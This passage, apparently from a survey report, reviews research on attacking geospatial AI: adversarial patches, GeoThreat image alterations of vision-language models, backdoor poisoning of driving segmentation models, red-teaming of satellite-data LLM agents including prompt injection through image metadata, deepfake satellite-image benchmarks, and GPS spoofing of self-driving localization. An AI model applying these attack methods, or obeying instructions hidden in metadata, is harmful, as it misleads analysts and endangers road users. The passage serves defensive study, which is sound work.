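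They also measured how much each step contributed against digital patches that the attacker had designed with full knowledge of the defence. The random patches raised the average score from 0.14 to 0.25. Blacking out the background raised it to 0.59, but with many false detections. The final round removed most of those and raised the score to 0.62. The best competing defence reached 0.30 under comparable attacks.

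In tests with printed patches on real cars, the ARMOR detector's average score was 0.75, well above the usual threshold, but those patches were all designed against the original, undefended detector. A determined attacker would design a patch against ARMOR, and the strongest digital patch of that kind lowered the score to 0.48, just below the threshold. In a test with palm-sized toy cars moving fast enough to blur, the ARMOR detector scored lower than the ordinarily trained one when the cars had no patch (0.65 against 0.95) but higher when they had one (0.59 against 0.23).

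### GeoThreat: altering the image file

Some attackers don't need to print anything because they have access to the image file between the camera and the model. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack on vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. Their method alters a picture of one place so that the model describes another. In one example, models described a residential area as a car park.

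The attacker starts with the picture to be altered and a target picture of the scene the model should report. Software then makes small changes to the first picture to move its embedding towards the target's. It matches both the overall content of the two pictures and the regions that matter most for changing what the model reports. Each colour value can change by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which keeps the difference hard for a person to see.

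The software needs access to a model's internal workings to compute the changes. Fu and colleagues used five versions of CLIP, a publicly available family of models that turn images into embeddings. They then gave the altered pictures to other models whose internal workings the attack had not used. This is called a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that different models share weaknesses. Using several models to prepare the attack helps because a change that misleads all five is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

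The main test used 500 pairs of images from two public collections, UCM and SIRI-WHU. The researchers counted an attack as successful when a language model rated the altered image's caption as sufficiently similar to the target's caption, a standard that no unaltered image met.

| Model | Success, UCM image altered | Success, SIRI-WHU image altered |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0% | 88.0% |
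| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| GeoChat | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat | 70.8% | 72.6% |

GeoChat and TeoChat were trained for overhead imagery, but this evidently gave them little protection. GPT-5-mini, the only commercial model in the table, was the hardest to mislead, although GeoThreat still outperformed the best earlier method, which had success rates of only 30% and 39% against it. In a second test, which also included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models had to choose a scene category from a list. GeoThreat again had the highest success rate against every model. Both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

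The pictures in these experiments were 224 pixels on a side. Satellite images are far larger, and a real system would probably split, resize or compress them, any of which might undo such delicate changes. A digital signature applied by the camera would also reveal the alteration. Without one, the attack is harder to notice than a fabricated image, because an analyst who looks at the file sees the right place with nothing obviously wrong, even though the model's output is wrong.

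### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning takes place before the model is trained. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of data poisoning, the trained model errs only when the input contains a particular mark, called a trigger.

Suppose a model is being trained to label every pixel in street photographs. An attacker adds a faint circle to the cars in some of the training pictures and changes the labels of those cars to "road". The model learns to recognize ordinary cars from the other pictures, but it learns from the poisoned ones to label cars with the circle as road. Its owner may test it on photographs without the circle and find nothing wrong.

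In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) carried out attacks of this kind on models for self-driving vehicles. Using BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, they made the models label cars as road, empty road as cars, cars as people and pavements as drivable road. Success rates for the three models were between 91% and 98%. If vehicles use such a model to build road maps, the maps could also show pavements as drivable road.

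The attacker did not need to know the victim's model. Zhang and colleagues chose triggers with a substitute model and found that different substitutes led to much the same choices. They also describe conditional backdoors, which would be harder to find by testing. One example affects only red cars with the trigger. None of the six existing defences they tried reliably stopped the attacks.

Success depended heavily on the object, however. The trigger turned 94% of cars into road, but only 41% of riders and 1% of trains. Moving it off the car reduced its success from 94% to 70%. Nor did the models always perform normally on clean pictures. One of them, PSPNet, had an accuracy score of 0.59 without poisoning and 0.49 after the attack on pavements, a drop that a careful buyer might notice. (The score measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones.)

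These driving tests are only indirect evidence about Earth-observation foundation models such as Prithvi. The first stage of training these models usually involves no labels that an attacker could falsify, but the later adaptation does. Someone who adapts a model to map floods may have only 500 labelled images, so five bad ones would be 1% of the total. It is not known whether so few could plant a working backdoor, or whether a backdoor planted during the first stage would survive adaptation. The second possibility deserves testing because one foundation model can serve many users.

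### Agents that fetch geographic data

An attacker can target a language-model agent through the wording of a user's request or through the data the agent fetches. The 2026 tests by two overlapping teams at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere used only the wording of requests.

In the earlier paper, *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026) tested agents built for SkyWatch, which sells access to satellite images. An attacking language model conversed with the agents and adjusted its approach after each reply, while another model scored its success from 0 to 1. Attempts to make the agents issue malformed or excessive data requests averaged 0.09. More than half scored zero, but a few succeeded completely. Attempts to lead the agents off topic averaged 0.19. Instructions in the agents' own prompts helped somewhat, and a separate guardrail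 agent that screened messages stopped every attack. A guardrail that refused every message would also stop every attack, so a buyer would want to know how many legitimate requests this one blocks.

Gao, Kotta and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems*, ran 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of attack on a commercial system, with at most three turns per conversation:

- Two kinds of attack sought passwords, access keys or internal settings. Neither ever succeeded.
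- Requests for recipes, game code and other unrelated help succeeded in 77% of conversations.
- Demands for impossible products, such as satellite images with 2 cm resolution, succeeded in 29%.
- Requests for a product recommendation without a usable location succeeded in 21%.

The other three kinds of attack succeeded in between 1% and 39% of conversations. The researchers then added examples of attacks to the agents' instructions. The success rate for unrelated requests fell to 66%, but with only 100 conversations before the change and 100 after, the drop could be due to chance. Results for impossible products and missing locations hardly changed. The researchers used the same language model for the agents, the attacker and the judge, so a weakness in that model could affect both the attack and its scoring.

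These attacks differ in how much they could harm the person using the system. A user who gets a satellite-data service to provide a recipe mostly wastes the provider's money. It is more worrying when the service agrees to supply an image that can't exist, because an honest customer who insists on something impossible might get the same answer and plan around it.

Attacks through the data would affect people making ordinary requests. An image file often comes with a text description, where somebody could hide an instruction, such as to ignore a newer image of the same place. An agent that reads the description might then obey the instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. In the later study, Gao and colleagues list injection through geospatial metadata as a subject for future work. Their success rates therefore provide little evidence about this kind of attack, and the failure of the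 password attacks does not show that agents are safe from it.

### Would anyone use a patch in the field?

Armies already have paint, nets and decoys, so they may have little reason to use adversarial patches. A net can hide a lorry from people as well as from software, and using one does not require a copy of the enemy's model. A patch may stop working when the model changes, and it leaves the vehicle visible to anyone who looks at the picture. Shrestha and colleagues cite tests of printed patches by Hartnett and colleagues, who found attacks on overhead detectors much harder in practice than earlier work had suggested and concluded that the real threat may be lower.

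Some laboratory results support the sceptic. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, average precision was 56% without a patch, 20% with a randomly patterned roof sheet and 6% with an optimized one. Against SegFormer-B0, Shrestha and colleagues' printable decal succeeded 13% of the time, and a plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8% of the time. Against RetinaNet, an ordinary decal caused two-thirds as many missed vehicles as the optimized one. Much of the effect therefore comes from covering part of the vehicle, which paint can do. Distance also supports the sceptic's case, because a 2-metre decal would be only about seven pixels wide in a satellite image with 30 cm pixels.

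But covering the roof does not always explain the result. In Wang and colleagues' drone footage of a car park, a random patch lowered the undefended detector's score only from 0.78 to 0.66, while an optimized one lowered it to 0.04. Attackers don't always need the exact model, since a patch designed against the publicly available starting model also weakened the version further trained on local images. The attack worked less well on a different design. When the same researchers tried a patch made for YOLOv3 on a much smaller, newer detector with local training, the detector's score fell only from 0.66 to 0.55.

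A patch also has practical advantages over a net. Crews usually have to remove a net before driving away, but a roof sheet can stay in place. In the printed results that Woo and Lee report, the sheet reduced the score of moving cars by about 70%. A person could still see the car, but this matters less where software decides which of thousands of images an analyst opens, because the analyst may never open the image with the missed vehicle.

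The objection is therefore strongest for printed patches viewed by high-flying drones or satellites, and weaker for patches aimed at a low, fixed camera whose detection model is public. It hardly applies to altered files or poisoned training data, because paint and nets cannot replace them, though both require access that an outsider may not have. A direct comparison would put patches, plain paint and nets on the same vehicles under the same cameras, and count how many vehicles the software and a human analyst each missed.

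## Benchmarks for detecting fabricated satellite images

Adversarial patches and altered files target the software that reads an image. A fabricated image can also mislead the analyst, because it shows ground that doesn't exist. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often detectors catch fabricated images.

### The 2019 warning and the fake Tacoma

At a conference in March 2019, Todd Myers, an automation lead at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), gave an example of the danger, reported in *The Newest AI-Enabled Weapon* (Tucker, 2019). In it, an adversary doctors satellite images so that computer-assisted analysts report a bridge over an important river. Troops train for a route across the bridge, then arrive to find that it doesn't exist. Myers said that China was already manipulating scenes in this way, but the article describes no case of it.

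Two years later, geographers who wanted to study such fakes still had no safe way to get one, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep fake geography*, made their own. They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. Their version, CycleGAN, learns to translate between two kinds of image in both directions. A network $G$ turns a street map $x$ into a satellite-style picture, and a network $F$ turns a satellite picture $y$ into a map. Training rewards realism, but it also tries to keep the following quantity small, averaged over many images:

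$$\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1.$$

This is the difference between each original image and the version produced by converting it and then converting it back. If $G$ dropped a street, $F$ could not restore it, and the difference would grow.

The researchers trained one such model on images of Beijing and another on images of Seattle, then gave each a map of a Tacoma neighbourhood. Both fakes kept roughly the same roads and building positions as the real neighbourhood, according to the University of Washington (2021). The Beijing version had the dark shadows of taller buildings, while the Seattle version had low buildings and greenery. In *Satellite Image Spoofing*, Xu and Zhao (2018) had already done much the same with Corvallis, using the styles of Beijing, Seattle and New York.

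Zhao and colleagues then compared real and fake images on 26 measures, such as colour and sharpness, and found differences on 20 of them. According to Binghamton University, the fakes were dimmer and had sharper edges, and their roofs were mottled where real roofs had an even colour. GANs also tend to leave faint patterns that repeat at regular intervals, and *Deep Fake Geography?* (Zhao, 2022) lists these patterns among the reasons for choosing the measures.

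A detector built on the 26 measures caught 94% of the fakes but had an overall reliability of only 73%, according to Defense One's *A Better Way to Spot Deep-Faked Satellite Images* (2021). If reliability means the share of all images classified correctly, and half of the images were real, the detector correctly identified only about 52% of the real ones.

The warning and the study are both history now. They concerned GANs, and most newer generators work differently.

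### How forgers make newer fakes

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, software mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $a_t$ falls from 1 (a clean image) towards 0 (pure noise). The model learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text description, a street map or an outline of the scene. This no longer takes any expertise. Google Earth gained a tool in 2026 that draws a satellite-style view from a typed request, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes.

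A forger who wants to add one bridge doesn't need a whole new landscape. Editing a real photograph leaves the surroundings genuine, and there are several ways to do it:

- Splicing pastes in part of another image.
- Copy-move duplicates something from the same image, such as a parked aircraft.
- Inpainting has a generative model fill a chosen area. The forger can paste only that area back into the original, or keep the model's version of the whole picture, in which pixels outside the area may have changed slightly too.

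Some of these edits are harder to make in overhead images. A car is a few metres long, and the pixel size of a satellite image is usually known, so anyone can measure an object that looks wrong. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, note that an inpainting model tends to stretch an object to fill the available space. For the ten inpainted images among their 30 fakes, they had to correct the scale and choose the locations by hand.

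### What detectors look for

Some detectors measure traces in the pixels, such as repeating patterns or noise unlike a camera's. Others rely on what the image shows. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) lists repeated stretches of terrain, disconnected roads and shadows that don't match. Detectors for fake faces can also use blinking or signs of a pulse, but satellite images of land don't provide these cues.

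Yerzhanuly compared how well two common kinds of network detect GAN-made images. A vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of a picture, classified 95% of the images correctly, against 87% for a convolutional network, which builds up from small neighbourhoods. The convolutional network sometimes misclassified real images of deserts and cloudy seas as fake, presumably because they have so little detail. The test images came from the same datasets used to train both networks, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either would detect images from an unfamiliar generator.

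### The Oak Ridge dataset

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, released the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset (GDD) in 2026 to test that case. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) contains 18,410 images, 8,500 real and 9,910 fake. The real images come from six existing collections of satellite and aerial photographs. The fakes include 7,500 wholly synthetic images from eight generators and 2,410 edited photographs.

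Arndt and colleagues trained five detectors on images from three of the real collections and five of the generators, then tested them in three ways. The first test used new images from the same collections and generators. The second used the same collections but took its fake images from three generators not used in training. The third and hardest test used fakes from those three generators and real images from three collections not used in training.

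All five detectors begin by turning the image into an embedding. UnivFD, AIDE and Co-Spy use CLIP, and AIDE and Co-Spy add measurements of fine texture or noise. SimLBR and DINOv3-sup use DINOv3, a general image model. DINOv3-sup is the simplest to describe. It multiplies each number in the embedding $z$ by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}.$$

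A high score means "fake". Only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ change during training.

The table gives the share of images that each detector classified correctly, with the hardest test broken down into real and fake.

| Detector | Familiar data | New generators | New generators and collections | Hardest test: real | Hardest test: fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-sup | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
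| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| SimLBR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| UnivFD | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Co-Spy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The best detectors score 0.99 on familiar data, but all five score between 0.69 and 0.82 on the hardest test. That test has only 2,000 images, so the gap between DINOv3-sup and AIDE could easily be due to chance.

The dataset's image counts imply that the two harder tests share the same 1,000 fakes, so any difference between them comes from the real photographs. Co-Spy's accuracy on real images fell from 0.89 to 0.54 when the collections changed, so it was treating unfamiliar photography as a sign of forgery. Most of its errors were on OrbitalNet, a collection of satellite images of buildings, where it labeled 272 of 333 real pictures as fake. Cloud, low contrast and empty landscapes were common among the hardest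 OrbitalNet pictures. Raising the contrast cut false alarms there from 100 to 81 for AIDE and from 87 to 63 for SimLBR, but increased them from 40 to 44 for DINOv3-sup.

Detection rates also varied widely among the three generators, which the average obscures. DINOv3-sup caught 324 of the 333 fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general-purpose generator whose satellite pictures often had telltale symmetry or grids of tiny buildings. It caught only 101 of the 333 from RSPaint, an inpainting model for overhead imagery. The highest detection rate for RSPaint fakes was 58%, by Co-Spy, which also raised many false alarms. A forger can choose the generator, so a detector's lowest rate may matter more than its average.

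Arndt and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy on the hardest test fell from 0.82 to 0.77 when they replaced its underlying model, the general version of DINOv3, with a version trained only on 493 million satellite images. The general version was trained on about 1.7 billion web images, and they suggest that the variety of those images helped more than specialization.

### From one dataset to another

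Earlier datasets were often much larger. For *RSFAKE-1M*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gathered 500,000 real images and generated 50,000 fakes with each of ten diffusion models. Detectors not trained on this dataset classified 50% to 61% of its images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary image classifier trained on it reached 99.9%.

Classifiers trained on one generator's fakes did not always detect another's. When Tan and colleagues trained a classifier only on fakes from GeoSynth's text-guided model, it was almost perfect on those and on fakes from a closely related GeoSynth model, but scored between 50% and 54% on the other eight models. A classifier trained on RSPaint's fakes did much better, scoring about 97% or more on seven of the nine other models. The fakes that are hardest to detect may therefore be the most useful for training.

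Arndt and colleagues repeated the test between whole datasets. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on fakes, because some datasets have unequal numbers of each. DM-AER, from 2022, has about seven fakes for every real image, so a detector that labeled every image fake would have an ordinary accuracy of 88% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Training set | Real images | Fake images | Source of the fakes | Five detectors, same set | Average on the other three sets |
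|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 4,032 | 4,032 | One GAN | 0.98–1.00 | 0.60 |
| DM-AER | 140,000 | 1,000,000 | One GAN | 0.70–1.00 | 0.64 |
| RSFAKE-1M | 500,000 | 500,000 | Ten diffusion models | 0.88–0.98 | 0.63 |
| GDD (wholly synthetic images) | 8,500 | 7,500 | One GAN, seven diffusion models | 0.65–0.99 | 0.71 |

Any detector trained on the Tacoma fakes can thus reliably detect them, but that training helps little with other datasets. All five detectors transferred better after training on GDD than on RSFAKE-1M, although GDD has only about 2% as many images. The likely reason is GDD's greater variety. Every real image in RSFAKE-1M comes from one collection, so a detector can score well by learning what that collection looks like. Older sets also contain blurred or warped features and even website logos, according to Arndt and colleagues' account of their earlier 30 fakes,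 and these flaws make the fakes too easy to detect.

Even so, 0.71 is well below 0.99. SimLBR did best after training on GDD, averaging 0.86 on the other sets, while UnivFD averaged 0.54.

### Finding the altered part

Myers's bridge would probably be a local edit, and the detection scores above are only for wholly synthetic images. Arndt and colleagues tested edited photographs separately, by asking software to mark the altered pixels. They scored it by

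$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of altered pixels that the software marked, $FP$ the number of genuine pixels it marked by mistake, and $FN$ the number of altered pixels it missed. If a false bridge covers 100 pixels and the software marks 80 of them plus 20 pixels of river, the score is 0.8.

The released version of TruFor, a tool for detecting edits in ordinary photographs, averaged 0.62 on GDD's edits. Further training on GDD raised its average to 0.80. When trained instead on FLDCF, an earlier set of edited satellite images, TruFor scored 0.95 on that set but 0.27 on GDD. FLDCF's edits fill random areas and try to restore what was there before, which a forger would not want to do.

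| Kind of edit | TruFor as supplied | TruFor after training on GDD |
|---|---|---|
| Random square from another image | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Object from another image | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Inpainted area pasted into the original | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Random square from the same image | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Object from the same image | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Whole picture regenerated by the inpainting model | 0.35 | 0.75 |

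A copied object is probably hard to find because it has the same lighting and camera noise as everything around it. In a regenerated picture, the model may leave traces throughout the image, so they don't show which part was edited. The size of the edit affected detection less than one might expect.

These averages cover only edited images, so they don't measure how often TruFor would mark something in an untouched photograph. An analyst would need to know that before trusting it to find fake bridges. The test edits were also of the same kinds as the training edits, and a single model did all the inpainting.

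### When fakes are rare

Half the images in GDD's hardest test are fake, which is far from what an archive would contain. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is fake and an agency screens 100,000 images with DINOv3-sup, which classified 93% of the real images and 72% of the fakes correctly. There are 100 fakes, and it flags 72 of them. It also flags 7% of the 99,900 real images, or about 7,000. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the images is fake, $s$ is the share of fakes the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged image is fake is

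$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If a detector flags 72 of 100 fake images along with about 7,000 real ones, about 1% of the flagged images are fake. Checking them all at five minutes each would take analysts almost 590 hours, and the other 28 fakes would still get through. If every fake came from RSPaint, the detector would catch about 30 of them, with the same number of false alarms.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 7% to about 0.07% without the detector missing more fakes. Running a second detector on the flagged images would help if its errors were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 52 true alarms and 490 false ones. But several of the GDD detectors did poorly on the same OrbitalNet pictures, so a second detector would probably remove fewer false alarms than if the errors were independent.

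The result is very different for images that are already suspect. Suppose a newsroom collects pictures from anonymous accounts during a war, and half of them are fake. About 91% of the pictures the same detector flagged would be fake. But about 23% of the pictures it passed would also be fake, so the newsroom still couldn't publish a picture just because the detector had passed it.

### How well people do

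Zhao and colleagues found their own fakes nearly impossible to tell from real images by eye, but they did not measure this. *Evaluation of synthetic aerial imagery using unconditional generative adversarial networks* (Yates, Hart and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled test in which 94 people, mostly students, academics and data scientists, were shown 100 pairs of small aerial images. One image in each pair was real and the other came from StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2019. People picked out the fake about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

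Experience with such images seemed to help. The 60 people who reported little experience scored 63%, and the eight who reported a lot scored 84%, though eight people are too few to be sure. Fakes of towns were slightly easier to spot than fakes of countryside (70% versus 66%), probably because a warped roof or road stands out more than blurred woodland.

Choosing between two pictures is easier than judging one alone. A standard model of such judgements assumes that each picture gives the viewer a noisy impression of fakeness and that the viewer has no bias towards either answer. A score of $p$ on pairs then corresponds to a score on single images of

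$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, 68% on pairs becomes about 63% on single images, and the experienced group's 84% becomes about 76%. Yates and colleagues also point out that their viewers knew a fake was present, while someone reading the news usually doesn't.

People and software seem to rely on different features. Yates (2023), in *Accurate detection methods for GAN-generated earth observation images using expert visual perception*, tracked viewers' eyes and found that experts searched the images more effectively than novices. A detector guided by data on where experts looked did better than one without it, which suggests that people and software could work well together.

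No published experiment appears to have tested working imagery analysts on overhead images generated by diffusion models. The nearest evidence concerns photographs of people. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested 32 US intelligence analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026). Before training, the analysts classified 72% of the images correctly. Members of the public had scored about 75% on a larger set that included those images, so the job alone gave the analysts no obvious advantage. After a 30-minute lesson on telltale signs of AI generation, the analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), mostly because they mistook fewer real photographs for fakes.

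It isn't clear how much of such a lesson would carry over to satellite images, which can have inconsistent shadows but not malformed hands or waxy skin. People's accuracy on everyday pictures also depends heavily on which pictures researchers choose. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found 62% accuracy among more than 12,500 people, while Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% with deliberately difficult examples.

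### Getting a fake into a working system

Benchmarks measure how well a detector identifies the fake images it is given, but not how hard it is for a forger to get a fake into the data an agency uses. An outsider has few ways to do this when an agency receives images directly from its own satellites. Myers said in 2019 that intelligence agencies could defeat fakes by collecting a second image of the same place from a different source, although this was slow and expensive. Defense One adds that NGA can compare public images with classified ones, which the public can't do. But NGA increasingly relies on commercial data, and SpaceNews quotes Jay Moeder, a senior adviser there, calling the integrity of that data a challenge for government and industry together.

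How an image reaches an analyst also affects how much evidence comes with it. A satellite company's file normally records the time, place and sensor, so an analyst can check whether the shadows fit the sun's position at that hour. A screenshot on social media has usually lost this information, and may also have lost the pixel traces that detectors need. Kamali and colleagues note, in reviewing earlier work, that compression, cropping and resizing all reduce detectors' accuracy. Benchmark scores from clean files may therefore be higher than detectors would achieve on the images that most need checking.

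The scores also don't reflect how much harm an error could do. A missed fake of a bridge on an invasion route counts the same as a missed fake of a wheat field. A fake can also cause trouble without fooling anyone for long. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture showing severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues recount that Network Rail stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, which delayed 32 services. A detector that is right four times out of five would hardly have justified skipping the inspection.

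## Simulation and field tests of false position signals

In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin led a yacht off course in the Mediterranean without touching its controls. With permission, they brought aboard a transmitter that gradually replaced the genuine GPS signals with false ones, which showed the yacht drifting to one side. The crew corrected for the drift and so steered off their intended line, while the display showed them returning to it. Bhatti and Humphreys described the trial in 2017 in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, which Shen and colleagues cite as evidence that spoofing works on real vehicles. A self-driving car should be harder to mislead, because it has other ways to measure its position.

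### How a car combines its sensors

Most of the tests on cars used Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In Apollo, inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation 200 times a second, lidar map matching supplies a position five times a second, and a GNSS receiver supplies one every second.

Between the other readings, the inertial sensors' errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error $\beta$ produces, after time $t$, a position error of

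$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is half a centimetre after one second and 18 metres after a minute, so lidar and GNSS have to keep correcting it.

The car's cameras may not reveal a false position either. In Apollo and similar designs, the perception software detects obstacles, and only the localization software determines whether the car is in its lane, so a car could detect every pedestrian correctly and still steer towards the kerb.

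### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues took a four-minute drive that Baidu's team had recorded in Sunnyvale, California, and searched for the false GPS positions that would push Apollo's position estimate furthest sideways within ten seconds. In 71% of the ten-second windows, even the best sequence they found moved the estimate less than 50 centimetres. On a synthetic drive with no sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 centimetres. Fusion therefore protects a car most of the time, but in 14% of the windows on the real drive, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially because the filter had started to discard the lidar readings.

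The odds of such a takeover were about 21 times higher if the filter's own uncertainty was large at the start, and about 12 times higher if the lidar's was. Nobody outside the car can see either uncertainty, so the team's attack, FusionRipper, finds the right moment by trial. It first holds the false position slightly to one side of the true one. While the lidar corrections are strong, the car hardly drifts. If the car drifts as far as a lane line, GNSS is evidently getting more weight than usual, and the attack rapidly increases the shift.

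The researchers set two goals: moving the car off the road (the off-road goal) and moving it into the opposite lane (the wrong-way goal). On a local road, a car in the middle of its lane leaves the road after moving about 0.9 metres sideways and is in the opposite lane after 2.4 metres. On a highway, the distances are 1.9 and 2.9 metres.

The researchers tested FusionRipper on six recorded drives, starting a new attack at each GPS reading. Within two minutes, it reached the off-road goal from at least 97% of the starting points on every drive, and the wrong-way goal from at least 91%. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. Each stage was much less effective alone. On the Sunnyvale drive, the constant shift reached the off-road goal 14% of the time and the rapid increase 10%, while random false positions reached it 4% of the time.

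The headline rates overstate how reliably the attack works. Attempts that start a second apart cover nearly all of the same drive, so one vulnerable moment can make dozens of them succeed. The researchers also tried every combination of attack settings on each drive and used the best one for that drive. With settings chosen on other drives, success averaged 84% for the off-road goal and 81% for the wrong-way goal.

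Five of the six drives came from a public collection that had no suitable HD map, so the team fed Apollo perfect positions in place of lidar matches. This should have made the attack harder, and it left only one four-minute drive to test FusionRipper against the errors of real lidar matching.

Because recorded data can't respond to steering, the researchers calculated how Apollo's steering would have changed the Sunnyvale data. The rates fell only slightly, to 97% and 94%. They also ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a concrete barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. The car was travelling at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, according to the *FusionRipper* project page. No one transmitted a radio signal in these tests. As Shen, Won and colleagues explain in *Demo*, a 2021 workshop paper, their software intercepted the simulated GPS positions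 and replaced them with false ones.

Before publishing, Shen and colleagues notified 29 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles. They reported that by January 2021, 17 had started to investigate and one was already working on a fix. They named none of the companies and gave no findings from the investigations, so the figures don't show how many fleets were vulnerable. They advised companies to keep safety drivers in their cars for the time being.

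Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) followed with a physical test in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, using a self-driving chassis the size of a real car. Under attack, the vehicle left its lane, and they had to stop it by hand to prevent a collision. When they added software that compared the estimated position with the lane lines in the camera's view, the vehicle detected the attack and stopped in its lane.

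On recorded drives, the lane check caught every attack and raised no false alarms. It needs visible lane markings, but only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on a stretch without them. A car that stops in a traffic lane is still a hazard, particularly on a highway.

### The Ghost Navigator: timing an attack by the car's motion

The 2020 study had found no significant link between a car's acceleration and takeovers, but *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that a false position has more effect when the car is accelerating or cruising fast. Its attack, MSAF, therefore starts at those times instead of waiting for the car to drift.

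Part of the reason is geometrical. The filter estimates the car's heading and speed along with its position, and an error in one can spread to the others. If the heading estimate is wrong by a small angle $\delta$, in radians, the car's forward speed $v$ and forward acceleration $a$ acquire false sideways components of about

$$v_\perp \approx v\,\delta, \qquad a_\perp \approx a\,\delta.$$

An error of one degree adds 26 centimetres per second of sideways motion when the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and none when it is standing still.

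To isolate the effect, the researchers simulated drives without sensor noise and moved the GPS position 2 metres to one side. At walking pace, the filter's estimate moved about 20% less than they expected. At 15 metres per second it moved about 15% more than expected, and the excess levelled off at around 16% at higher speeds. Strong acceleration had a similar effect and also made the filter give more weight to GPS positions. Turning more sharply at a constant speed made almost no difference.

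They then removed GPS velocity from the filter's inputs, leaving only GPS position. The estimate moved about 17% too far at every acceleration they tried. Acceleration therefore seems to affect the estimate mainly through the way the filter uses GPS velocity.

Speed had little effect in a test on Apollo that used data from a real car travelling at between 0.5 and 4.5 metres per second. The sideways error grew with speed, but the averages all lay between 4.6 and 5.2 metres, so a ninefold increase in speed changed the result by no more than about 13%. The researchers' own simulation predicted Apollo's errors closely, with an average discrepancy of 1.3%.

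#### Success rates on three fusion systems

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attacked three fusion programs: Apollo's, which they could run but not inspect, an open-source program called Shenlan, and the one they had written for their simulations. For each drive, they first looked for the most vulnerable point and the best settings, then made 100 attempts there. On one Baidu recording, attacks during acceleration reached the off-road goal 98% of the time and the wrong-way goal 93% of the time, compared with 91% and 85% for attacks during cruising. For every other combination of program and drive, all attempts reached their goals.

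These rates apply to the weakest moment of a drive that the attacker has already studied, so they don't carry over to a stranger's car on an unfamiliar road. The attacks' perfect score on Shenlan is also poor evidence for the GPS velocity explanation because, according to the project page for *The Ghost Navigator*, Shenlan doesn't use GPS velocity.

In a more realistic test, MSAF started at random points within the acceleration and cruising phases, and FusionRipper started at random points anywhere on the route. Both attacks were tested with three times the normal inaccuracy. Shen and colleagues had also tested FusionRipper with tripled errors in 2020, on a recording from Baidu, so the two sets of results can be compared.

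| Attack | Who tested it | Errors added | Off-road | Wrong-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper | Its designers | None | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| FusionRipper | Its designers | Tripled | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| FusionRipper | The MSAF team | Tripled | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| MSAF | The MSAF team | Tripled | 82.0% | 73.5% |

MSAF easily beat FusionRipper in tests by MSAF's designers. But it did no better there than FusionRipper had done in its own designers' tests. The two teams' tests probably differed in their settings and in the errors they included, so this comparison is imperfect too, but it makes the size of the improvement doubtful. MSAF's advantage in consistency is clearer. Its successful attacks never took longer than 32 seconds, while FusionRipper sometimes needed nearly 80.

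#### Trials on a real vehicle

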